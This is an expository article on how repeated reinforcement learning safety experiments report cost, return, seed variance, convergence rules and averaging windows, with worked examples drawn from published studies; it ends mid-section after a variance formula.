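# Reporting convergence and variance in repeated reinforcement learning safety experiments

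## What a repeated training experiment produces

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts on it and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers train robot controllers, game players, simulated drivers and language models this way. Some want to know whether the resulting agents are safe, such as whether a car avoids the barriers when driving fast or whether a system lets its operators switch it off. To find out, they train the same system several times, because two runs of the same code can produce agents that behave differently. Such an experiment produces thousands of measurements, but papers usually report only one or two numbers with an error bar. Researchers make several choices when they reduce the measurements to the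 published numbers, and a safety result can depend on those choices.

### Agents, returns and cost limits

The agent's policy, for which the usual symbol is $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network does this work. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the agent finishes, fails or runs out of time. The return is the total reward of one episode,

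$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor while they learn, so that near rewards count for more, but evaluations often report the plain total. Training alternates between playing out episodes and adjusting the network so that the return rises.

A designer who wants safe behaviour can subtract a penalty from the reward for each accident, but then has to decide how much progress one collision is worth. The constrained version of the problem avoids that exchange rate by keeping a separate count. Each unsafe event adds to a cost, and the total cost of an episode, $C$, has a limit $d$. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a study of simulated driving, state the problem in its standard form:

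$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all episodes the policy could produce. Their limit is 25. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, uses the same limit.

This constraint bounds only the average cost. Suppose a policy has zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 20, so it satisfies a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost eight times the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead requires $P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$, where $\ell$ is the cost limit and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of episodes that the designer will allow to exceed it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the same policy fails. Tetteh and Fleming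 train against the average but also count the episodes whose cost exceeds $d$ (violations) and $4d$ (catastrophes).

Cost should also be reported with return, because an agent that barely moves rarely hits anything. In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest driving setting, 28.6% of episodes under their new method had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% under the baseline. They concede that the lower cost may come partly from less active policies.

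### Ten runs of one algorithm

In 2018, Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that repeated runs can disagree badly, which then became a standard worry. They trained TRPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy, on HalfCheetah-v1, a simulated running robot. They did ten runs of two million time steps each, with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group.

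The two average curves were clearly different. A two-sample t-test, averaged over all of training, gave an absolute t-value of 9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. If someone had labelled one group "baseline" and the other "new method", the plot would have looked like a solid improvement. Henderson and colleagues directed their warning at published work that averaged fewer than five runs or picked the best few from a larger number.

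Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the experiment presents only one of them. It therefore shows that seeds alone can produce a spurious gap of this size, but not how often they would. The experiment also measured return rather than safety, but the mechanism isn't specific to return, and cost depends on the behavior of the same agents.

### What differs between runs of the same code

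In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) studied what the seed changes by isolating each source of randomness in training. They first built a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each available action, in which they controlled every source. Five runs on the Atari game Breakout then gave identical learning curves. Next they let one source vary at a time, training five agents for each source over 20 million time steps and testing every agent on 100 episodes. The relative standard deviation in the table is the typical spread of the five final scores as a percentage of their mean.

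| Source left free | What varies | Mean final score | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Data order | Which stored experiences each update uses | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Hardware | Rounding in the graphics processor's arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | Which random actions the agent tries | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Environment | Whether the game repeats the previous action | 29.0 | 37.7% |
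| Initialisation | The network's starting weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

The hardware row is surprising because its five runs began from the same weights and shared every random draw. They differed only in rounding errors, which took tens of thousands of steps to change a single action. The runs then drifted apart because an agent learns from the data its own actions produce, so a different action leads to different data and then to a different policy. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the opposite for image-generating models, where 24 retrainings from one seed ruled out numerical noise as the cause of the spread. This is probably because such a model trains on a fixed dataset that it cannot alter.

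The ranking in the table is not very reliable. With five runs per source, Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the spreads for exploration and initialisation. The environment runs also played a harder game, as their low mean score suggests. Data order has the smallest spread in final scores, but its spread rises to 21.5% using each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) instead of its last, because a single network once scored above 200.

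The sources of variation also cannot simply be added up. In *The FID Lottery*, the spread was 0.336 when only the training noise varied, 0.294 when only the initialisation varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. Independent sources of that size would combine to about 0.50, but varying all three together gave 0.44. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also describes the interactions between sources as non-additive. Fixing one source may therefore stabilise results less than one would expect from its separate figure.

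"We used five seeds" can mean several things, because a seed may not control every source of randomness in a run. Python, the numerical library NumPy and the training library PyTorch each have their own random number generator. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets them one by one, but it is easy to miss one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of vision-and-language models outside reinforcement learning, the seed controlled the starting weights but not the data shuffling, so all three runs saw the same examples in the same order. The study therefore reports its spread across runs as a lower bound.

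In the opposite failure, the same seed produces different agents. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents with the same effective configuration as the first. On the four seeds the sets shared, their catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 percentage points. The headline result, a fall in catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4%, is a difference of 12.2 points. Tetteh and Fleming therefore regard the direction of that effect as detectable but its size as imprecise, which seems right.

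### From every episode to one figure

A repeated training experiment produces nested data. Each method has several runs, each run yields many checkpoints, and the researcher tests each checkpoint on many evaluation episodes, during which the agent does not learn. Let $X(i, t, k)$ be the measurement, such as the cost, in episode $k$ of the checkpoint at time $t$ in run $i$. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) likewise separates variability across runs, across time within a run, and across episodes of a fixed policy. An agent can vary little in one of these ways and a lot in another.

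A published figure collapses all three, normally from the inside out. The episodes go first:

$$Y(i,t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} X(i,t,k).$$

Here the researcher decides what to measure in an episode, how many episodes $K$ to run, and whether to average the results. $Y$ could just as legitimately be the share of episodes above the limit, or the value from the worst episode. Either can lead to the opposite conclusion from the mean, as with the policy that had one disaster in ten episodes.

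Time goes next. Averaging over a window $W$ of checkpoints gives the run-level score,

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} Y(i,t).$$

Researchers must decide where the window begins and ends, which requires judging when training has settled. Tomilin and colleagues use the narrowest possible window. They test only the final policy of each run, on 128 episodes, so the score excludes the agent's behaviour earlier in training. In one of their tasks, which sets a speed limit for a simulated humanoid, they examined the training of four constrained methods. Three exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four satisfied it at the end.

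The last reduction runs over the $n$ runs, and for safety it may matter most. Two natural choices are

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q = \frac{\text{number of runs with } S_i \le d}{n}.$$

$M$ is the method's average cost across runs, and $Q$ is the share of runs that ended within the limit. If five runs have costs of 4, 6, 9, 11 and 80 and the limit is 25, $M$ is 22, so the method passes. But $Q$ is only 0.8, because one run produced an agent whose cost was more than three times the limit. Researchers often choose without comment whether to compare the average with the limit or to count the runs that fall within it.

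*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a result close to this invented one. It trains agents from recorded data and counts an agent as safe if its normalised cost is 1 or less. For a simulated drone it gives a cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds, on average well inside the limit. If the second number is the usual standard deviation across the seeds, the three costs can be roughly worked out. Costs cannot be negative, and three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.68 can have a standard deviation of at most $0.68 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 1.18$, which they reach only when two of them are zero. So two of the agents had almost no cost and the third had about 2.04, twice the limit. With six seeds the same table gives 0.74 ± 0.67, and the individual costs cannot be worked out from those figures.

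The summary table in *CRAX* gives each algorithm a "Safe%", which is the percentage of the eight environments in which the algorithm stayed within the limit. It differs from $Q$ because it counts environments rather than trained agents.

### Judging an agent and judging a method

Whether a trained agent is safe and whether its training method reliably produces safe agents are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish agents from algorithms with a comparison from animal research. An agent is like an individual rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies. Each training run draws one more individual from that subspecies, so a single run is not enough to describe the algorithm.

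A company about to install a particular controller needs to know how that controller will behave. It can freeze the network and test it on as many episodes as practical under the conditions the company expects. Running more episodes makes the estimate more precise, and the company doesn't need to repeat the training.

More test episodes per agent don't help answer the question about the method. Fifty episodes from each of ten agents, as in the hardest setting of Tetteh and Fleming, make 500 episodes but only ten samples of the training process. When Patterson and colleagues trained many agents with deep Q-learning on Cliff World, a small grid with a drop along one edge, a small subset learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. A small sample of agents could miss this behavior, and a million test episodes with one of the competent agents would not have revealed that the method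 sometimes produces agents that jump. Five runs from the same seed on a fully deterministic system would not help either, since they produce the same agent five times.

An unreliable training method is not necessarily dangerous. A developer could train ten agents, test them all, keep one that passes and discard the other nine. This works only if testing can identify a bad agent, and only until someone retrains the system for a new version or site. A claim that a technique makes agents safer is a claim about the method, because others will apply it to future agents.

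A repeated training experiment can give strong evidence about each agent but weak evidence about the training method. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. They tested a measure of behavioural dependence in each run against that run's own controls, and every result was statistically significant. Under the reward for accuracy, however, the three values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Anyone who had trained only the second of these agents would have reported a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction to the other two.

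## Deciding that a learning curve has converged

Researchers usually start the averaging window where they judge that training has converged. "Converged" can mean that more training would not change the agent's policy, that the measured score has stopped changing, or that the agent has reached the optimum, the best score any policy could get on the task. A plateau, a stretch of a learning curve with no change larger than a stated tolerance, shows only that the measured score is steady.

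Most rules for detecting a plateau come from general reinforcement learning, where researchers track return or success rather than cost. These rules need some adapting before they can support a claim about safety.

### What a plateau leaves open

A steady score doesn't imply a steady policy, because different policies can earn the same score. If two routes to a goal are equally long, an agent can switch between them with no change in return, even if one of them runs past a hazard. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, observed a network that kept changing after its score had levelled off. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in repeated phases, and in a control condition every phase had the same task, walking. Between the ends of consecutive phases, the groups of neurons that were active together kept fragmenting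 and re-forming. The robot may still have walked in the same way, since different networks can produce the same movements. A more direct test compares the action probabilities of consecutive checkpoints on a fixed set of situations $\mathcal{S}$:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) - \pi_t(a \mid s)\right|.$$

$D_t$ is 0 if no probability has changed and 1 if the two checkpoints have no action in common in any of the situations.

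A steady score also does not imply an optimum. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems until its accuracy on held-out problems reached a plateau. With GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, the model then averaged 59.87% on five benchmarks. When they gave each question a fixed total reward for the correct answers to share, and changed nothing else, the average after training rose to 66.53%, so the earlier plateau was not the model's limit. Each configuration had only one run, so any single gap could be partly due to the seed, but the average rose in all 12 combinations of two models and six algorithms.

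A failed attempt to improve on a plateau doesn't prove that the plateau is the optimum either. In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding the model for more varied output during the first 500 updates, then trained it normally for another 500. Neither version ended higher than the ordinary run. Someone who had tried only this remedy might have concluded that the model couldn't learn any more.

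Solving the same problem with a different method gives stronger evidence. Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, trained agents to control wells that flush contaminated water out of the ground. They treated a settled maximum return as a sign of the optimal policy, as is conventional, but also ran a conventional optimiser separately on each of several simulated sites. The agents' policies removed about as much contaminant as the optimiser's solutions. Few safety experiments have such a benchmark, so researchers can usually claim only that the score had levelled off.

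### Fixed budgets and judgement by eye

The simplest rule ends every run after the same amount of training, $T$. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule, training language-model agents for 120 updates on ScienceWorld, a set of simple text-based science experiments, and for 150 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores. A budget fixed in advance treats all methods alike and can't end a run early because of a lucky streak, but it doesn't show that the curve was flat when training ended.

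Researchers who judge convergence by eye apply no formula, so the scale of the plot can affect their decision. A rise from 60 to 63 looks like a plateau on an axis from 0 to 100 but like steady progress on an axis from 58 to 64. Researchers can also unintentionally wait longer for their own method to converge than for its rival. Jia and colleagues stopped training at a plateau but don't state the tolerance they used to identify it, so a reader can't reproduce that decision. They give exact settings for a second rule, but they used it only to mark convergence on finished curves.

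### Counting recent successes

If each episode ends in success or failure, a researcher can stop training once the agent has succeeded in at least $k$ of its last $n$ episodes:

$$\sum_{j=t-n+1}^{t} z_j \ge k,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is easy to explain and works without a smooth curve. With small $n$, however, an agent can meet it by luck.

Take an agent that succeeds half the time and isn't improving, and a rule of 9 in the last 10. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten results, ten contain exactly nine successes and one contains ten. The agent therefore meets the rule in $11/1024$, or 1.07%, of blocks of ten episodes. Over 100 separate blocks the chance of meeting it at least once is

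$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{11}{1024}\right)^{100} \approx 0.66.$$

In practice the researcher checks after every episode, so the blocks overlap and the agent has even more chances to meet the rule by luck. Meeting a noisy rule is therefore weaker evidence of convergence when the researcher checks it more often.

*Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (Sefrin, Radons and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional learning agent with one that uses simulated quantum search, in a small maze with a moving target. In some runs, training stopped once the agent had succeeded in 4 of its last 5 episodes. In others, it lasted a fixed 250 episodes. Under the 4-of-5 rule, the conventional agent finished after 94.2 episodes on average. In the fixed-length runs, its average success rate was only 69.3% after 100 episodes and reached 97.9% by episode 250. The 4-of-5 rule thus tended to end training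 well before the agent had finished learning. An agent with a constant success rate of 69.3% would meet it in about 51% of blocks of five episodes. Sefrin and colleagues used the 4-of-5 rule to compare how quickly the agents learned and the fixed-length runs to compare their final success, which are appropriate uses of each.

The counting rule is worse for safety, where failures are rare. If "success" means an episode without an accident, an agent that has an accident in 5% of its episodes will succeed in at least 9 out of 10 episodes about 91% of the time.

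### Measuring the change in return

Other rules test whether return is still changing. Dixit and ElSheikh compute the relative change after each update,

$$\delta_i = \left|\frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{\max(R_{i-1}, \epsilon)}\right|,$$

where $R_i$ is the average return after update $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A run counts as converged when $\delta_i$ has stayed below a tolerance $\delta$ for the last $n$ updates. They set $n = 25$ and $\delta = 0.2$. By the formula, 0.2 is a change of 20%, but their plot shows the same quantity in per cent, so they may have meant 0.2%.

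The unit matters because small changes compound. Over $n$ updates, return can grow by a factor of up to $(1+\delta)^n$ while every step stays within the tolerance. With $\delta$ at 0.2%, that is a total rise of about 5% over 25 updates. With $\delta$ at 20%, it is a factor of 95, although return in their task has a ceiling that rules this out in practice. Such a rule limits only how fast return can change, so a run can satisfy it and still have much left to learn.

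In Dixit and ElSheikh's experiment, deciding too early that learning had converged did little harm. They trained first on a coarse, fast simulation and used the rule to decide when to move to a finer one, where learning continued. On their first task, this took 61% less simulation time than ordinary training to reach an equally good policy, while switching at fixed intervals took 38% less. A premature decision does more harm when the researcher freezes the agent at that point and reports its safety.

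Jhunjhunwala and colleagues compare two adjacent windows instead of single updates, which reduces noise because each average covers many episodes. Their windows contain 50,000 episodes each. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean return in the earlier window, $\mu_2$ the mean in the later one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of return over both. A phase ends when

$$\frac{|\mu_2 - \mu_1|}{|\mu_1| + \epsilon} \le 0.05, \qquad \mu_2 \ge 500, \qquad |\mu_2 - \mu_1| \le \sigma.$$

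The condition on $\sigma$ matters only when $\sigma$ is below about 5% of the mean return. Checks begin after 250 million simulation steps, and a phase ends at 1.5 billion steps regardless of the return. The simulation runs 8,192 copies of the robot at once, so 50,000 episodes are only about six per copy.

The minimum return and the late start of the checks help avoid mistaking a curve that is flat because learning hasn't begun for one that has converged. In Xu and colleagues' test of a reduced version of their method, the agent earned almost nothing until update 40 and then climbed to a success rate of 50–60%. A flatness test with no minimum return could have stopped that run before update 40.

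Comparing windows can still miss slow late gains. If return rises by 4% from each window to the next, every comparison satisfies the 5% tolerance, yet return would be 48% higher after ten more windows. Someone who stops training the first time the comparison passes won't see that gain.

### Fitting a curve afterwards

Jia and colleagues' retrospective rule addresses slow gains by looking ahead. They fit a polynomial of degree five to the accuracy measurements, which they took every five updates, and evaluate the fitted curve $y$ at 400 evenly spaced points. Convergence is the earliest point $g$ that passes two tests:

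$$|y_{g+40} - y_g| \le \max(0.005,\ 0.02\Delta), \qquad \max_{j \ge g}(y_j - y_g) \le \max(0.005,\ 0.10\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest points of the fitted curve. The left-hand test requires the curve to be nearly flat over the next tenth of its length. The right-hand test limits the remaining gain, which is how much further the curve will rise. Both tests must hold for at least 24 points in a row. If the curve rises by 0.40 in total, it can change by at most 0.008 over the next tenth, and the remaining gain can be at most 0.04.

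The remaining-gain test is an improvement, but it requires the rest of the curve, so researchers can't use it to decide when to stop training. It also can't account for anything after the end of the run. If training continued and accuracy rose again, the fitted curve, $\Delta$ and the convergence point would all change.

Early convergence doesn't indicate quality. Jia and colleagues applied their rule to three runs that differed in how strongly training favoured higher-reward answers. The stronger this preference, the earlier the run converged, and the run with the weakest preference also ended with lower accuracy. Jia and colleagues also note that scaling studies, which fit curves to accuracy against computing power, find that the fitted ceiling depends on the algorithm.

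Researchers should apply any of these rules to each run separately. Suppose five runs each have a cost of 20, and the limit is 25. Later, four of them fall to 15 and the fifth rises to 40. The average is still 20, so the averaged curve is flat even though one agent now exceeds the limit.

### Plateaus that end

A run can also plateau convincingly and later lose what it had learned. If the researcher stops training at the plateau, the collapse never happens and the published curve looks stable. Stopping there may be acceptable if a developer will deploy the saved checkpoint without further training, but the curve is misleading if others will train with the method for longer.

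Agents that Xu and colleagues trained with plain GRPO had best scores on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks that averaged 83.3% across three runs, but their success rate often fell below 20% during training. A stopping rule that happened to end training while the success rate was high would have made the method look much more dependable than it was.

Convergence holds only for the conditions in which the researcher measured it, so a change in the task can also end a plateau. When Sefrin and colleagues moved the maze's target to a new path, the quantum-search agent, which had learned the old path better, at first succeeded about a tenth as often as the conventional agent, but overtook it after roughly 60 episodes.

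### When return is flat and cost is not

Cost needs its own test. Suppose an agent has a return of 500 and a cost of 20, the cost limit is 25, and the designer subtracts cost from return to get a single score of 480. If the cost rises to 32 while the return stays at 500, the agent exceeds the limit, but a curve of return alone doesn't change, and the combined score falls by only 2.5%, to 468, which is well within a 5% tolerance.

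This can happen whenever several policies earn similar returns at different costs. The reverse can also happen, when a constrained agent learns the task quickly and only later learns to do it safely. In CRAX's speed-limit task, three methods met the cost limit only later in training, so a researcher who stopped too soon would have recorded their agents as unsafe.

A relative tolerance also works badly for cost. When cost is close to zero, an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 is a 100% change but means very little. A tolerance set in units of cost works better, for instance one unit when the limit is 25.

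Many constrained methods make the problem harder because the penalty itself changes during training. They maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, follows the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. When cost is above the limit $d$, the weight grows and the agent becomes more cautious. But the weight is still high when cost gets back to the limit, so cost keeps falling. The weight then shrinks, the agent grows bolder and cost rises past the limit again.

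A simple model shows why this need not die out. Let $x$ be the agent's speed, and let return be $ax$ and cost be $bx$. If the agent adjusts its speed at rate $\alpha$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha(a - \lambda b), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta(bx - d).$$

Differentiating the equation for speed and substituting the one for the weight gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\alpha\eta b^2\left(x - \frac{d}{b}\right),$$

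which is the equation of a spring without friction. As long as $\lambda$ stays positive, speed swings forever around $d/b$, the speed at which cost equals the limit. In real training, diminishing returns to speed would damp the swings, while noise and large steps can keep them going.

Suppose the limit is 25 and cost swings between 10 and 40 once every 100 updates. Two adjacent windows of 100 updates both average 25, so the run appears to have converged at the limit, although half of its checkpoints exceed it. Shorter windows don't solve this. With windows of 50 updates, the two averages are equal only when the later window ends at the top or bottom of a swing. A researcher who stops the first time they are equal would save an agent with a cost of about 40 or about 10, depending on which came first. Repeated runs would show a large spread, mostly because of when each run stopped.

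A plot of each run's cost makes such swings easy to see. A numerical rule can detect them if it also caps the difference between the highest and lowest cost within the window. If the swings never become small, the run hasn't converged, and the researcher should report how high the cost gets and how often it exceeds the cost limit.

### Where averaging begins

Researchers can use a convergence rule to decide where the averaging window starts, either at the same update for all runs or at a separate update for each. Xu and colleagues ran each method three times and report two averages, one of each run's best success rate and one of performance "after convergence". Their method, EPO, is added to existing algorithms and keeps the randomness of the model's output within a band. The figures below are success rates in per cent on familiar tasks. The baseline is PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits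 the size of each update.

| Tasks | Method | Average of best scores | Average after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | PPO | 64.6 | 38.4 |
| ScienceWorld | PPO with EPO | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| ALFWorld | PPO | 95.8 | 72.3 |
| ALFWorld | PPO with EPO | 85.4 | 73.4 |

The ScienceWorld result doesn't depend on where PPO's window begins, because PPO's average over any window can't exceed its best score of 64.6%. On ALFWorld, plain PPO's best score is 10.4 points higher than EPO's, but EPO's average after convergence is 1.1 points higher than PPO's. A different starting point could plausibly reverse that 1.1-point lead.

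The choice of averaging window can change which run scores higher. Suppose two runs each have a budget of 120 updates. Run A reaches a success rate of 70% at update 40 and stays there. Run B stays at 30% until update 90, then jumps to 80% and stays there. With a common window starting at update 40, A scores 70% and B scores 49%. If B instead has its own window starting at update 90, it scores 80%.

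Separate windows can favour a method by removing its slow or unsafe stretches without an offsetting penalty. A researcher who chooses each start after seeing the curve may also be tempted to begin just after a dip. A run that never settles has no starting point, and if it is left out of the average for that reason, the method looks better because its worst failure isn't counted.

Defenders of separate windows reply that a common window penalises slow but sound runs. Run B produced the better final agent, and nobody would have deployed it at update 60. This argument is strong for a claim about finished agents, but much weaker if training happens on a physical robot, where an accident at update 60 does real damage, or if other users can run only 60 updates.

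It is probably best to train every run until the slowest has settled, then average all runs over a common window starting there. This takes more computing time, but it doesn't penalize slow learning, and the average still includes any later collapse of the faster runs. Training time still needs a limit in case some runs never settle.

### What to report

To check a claim of convergence, a reader needs the rule, the measure it tracks, the window length, and the tolerance with its unit. The report should also say whether the researchers fixed the rule before seeing the curves, and give the update at which each run met it. Even careful papers leave some of this unclear. When Jhunjhunwala and colleagues repeated their study with a robot arm, their text describes switching tasks at a plateau, but their table of settings lists a fixed million steps per task.

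The report should label runs that ended at the maximum budget separately from runs that met the convergence rule. Dixit and ElSheikh's program moves to the next simulation in both cases, so moving on doesn't show that learning had converged. The report should also give the number of runs that never converged, with their final return and cost, and include them in the total.

Retries need the same treatment. When a phase failed to reach the minimum return within its budget, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues returned to the previous checkpoint and retried with a new seed, up to twice. That is reasonable in a study of how trained networks are organised, but in a safety experiment it would understate the failure rate. A method that fails in 20% of independent attempts would appear to fail in only 0.8% of cases if each failure allowed up to two retries.

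## Averaging windows and the choice of checkpoint

A convergence rule can fix where an averaging window starts, but researchers still have to choose its length and whether it covers training episodes or separate tests. They may instead score a single saved checkpoint. Any of these choices can change whether a run's measured cost is above or below the limit.

### Smoothing a curve and scoring a run

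Researchers average neighbouring measurements for two purposes. Smoothing replaces each point of a learning curve with an average of nearby points, which makes the plot easier to read. Averaging over one fixed window gives the run-level score, which goes into the results table and the statistical tests. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) did both in *SB-TRPO*, where they trained simulated robots with an algorithm that aims for zero cost. Each point on their curves averages the past 20 epochs of 20,000 training steps each. Their final scores average the last 50 training episodes, so the end of a curve and the score in the table are different numbers.

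Smoothing can hide an unsafe epoch. Suppose a run has zero cost except in one epoch, when the cost reaches 200. A 20-epoch average turns this spike into a step 10 units high and 20 epochs long. Averaging over five runs, four of which had no spike, lowers the step to 2, so the plotted curve stays well below a limit of 25. Averaging over past epochs also delays every change. If cost is falling steadily, the smoothed curve shows the value from 9.5 epochs earlier.

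*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), a study of how agents learn from delayed rewards, leaves its curves for a video-recommendation task unsmoothed and shades the range from the lowest run to the highest. This suits safety measures well, because the upper edge of a cost plot then shows the worst run at every epoch. A researcher who prefers a smooth line can draw it over the raw one, but should compute scores from the raw measurements, because a 50-epoch window on a curve smoothed over 20 epochs reaches back 69 epochs.

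### Training episodes and frozen checkpoints

During training, an agent explores by choosing its actions partly at random, and its network keeps changing. An average of recent training episodes therefore mixes several slightly different agents, all acting with exploration noise. When researchers test a frozen checkpoint, they measure one agent and can choose whether to keep the randomness. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) sampled actions from a distribution during training but used only its mean in tests. Corcoll and colleagues also sampled actions in training and chose them deterministically in evaluation.

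Removing the randomness can greatly change the cost. Suppose a car aims to stay one metre from a barrier, and exploration shifts its position at each step by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of half a metre. The car touches the barrier in about 2.3% of steps, so about 90% of 100-step episodes include a collision. Without the noise, it never touches the barrier.

Tests can also underestimate the danger. Suppose a policy takes a safe route with probability 0.6 and a dangerous one with probability 0.4. A test that always uses the likelier action will show no accidents, but a deployed agent that samples its actions will take the dangerous route 40% of the time. Tests should therefore select actions the same way the deployed agent does.

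Wagner and colleagues are interested in the safety of the finished policy and assume that training happens where accidents do no harm, but their scores come from training episodes. If a developer deployed the policy without its random component, the published cost could be too high or too low.

### Windows in published experiments

The windows below range from a single checkpoint to a quarter of training. The share in the first row is based on an assumed episode length of 1,000 steps.

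| Experiment | What the score averages | Actions | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues, robot control | Last 50 training episodes | With exploration | About 0.25% |
| Corcoll and colleagues, video recommendation | Epochs 76 to 100 of 100, with 100 test episodes each | Deterministic | 25% |
| Corcoll and colleagues, film recommendation | Epoch 100 only, with 100 test episodes | Deterministic | One checkpoint |
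| Yun and colleagues, vehicle and drone control | One selected checkpoint, with 1,000 test episodes | Deterministic | One checkpoint |

A window counted in episodes does not cover a fixed amount of training. If a fall ends an episode and the agents fall after 100 steps, 50 episodes cover only 5,000 steps, or a quarter of an epoch. A method whose agents fail quickly therefore gets a shorter window than one whose agents last longer. Counting the window in steps or updates avoids this.

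The 50-episode window is also short compared with the changes it might miss. In a task where a car drives in circles, Wagner and colleagues saw policies with almost no cost temporarily become unsafe again. If such relapses took up a tenth of late training and each lasted much longer than the window, about nine runs in ten would end with a window that contains no relapse. The score would be accurate for the final agents, but stopping training at a slightly different time could produce an unsafe agent.

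They also report a cost of 0.98 ± 6.63 on this task for CPO, an established constrained method, and describe the second number as variability across five seeds. By the same bound as for the drone costs, five scores with this mean can have a standard deviation of at most $0.98 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 2.19$. The 6.63 must therefore come from at least 46 values, perhaps individual episodes or epochs, so a reader can't tell from it how much the five runs differed.

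Using the same tasks doesn't make the scores of two studies comparable either. Wagner and colleagues took their tasks from the benchmark introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extends OpenAI's older Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues define the constraint on discounted cost, in which later accidents count for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wagner and colleagues use, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Total cost counts both equally, so an agent can meet a limit on discounted cost but exceed the same limit on total cost.

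Reporting a rate also requires deciding how to calculate it over the window. In the video-recommendation experiment of Corcoll and colleagues, a session ended when the simulated user lost interest or after 30 recommendations. A filter that blocked videos similar to any earlier one raised the average return from 3.77 to 13.25. The gain came from longer sessions, and the reward per recommendation fell from 0.467 to 0.442. The researchers calculated this rate as total reward divided by total steps in the window.

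Averaging the rates of separate episodes can give a very different result from pooling their steps. If one episode ends in a collision after 10 steps and another lasts 990 steps without one, the average of the two rates is 0.05 collisions per step, but the pooled rate is 0.001. When accidents end episodes, researchers should report which calculation they used.

### How long a window should be

A longer window reduces noise, but less than the number of measurements suggests. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_w$ be the measurements in a window, each with variance $s^2$, and let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between two measurements $k$ places apart. The variance of their mean is the sum of all pairwise covariances divided by $w^2$. Each measurement contributes $s^2$ when paired with itself, and there are $2(w-k)$ ordered pairs at distance $k$, each contributing $s^2\rho_k$. Therefore

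$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{s^2}{w}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{w-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{w}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

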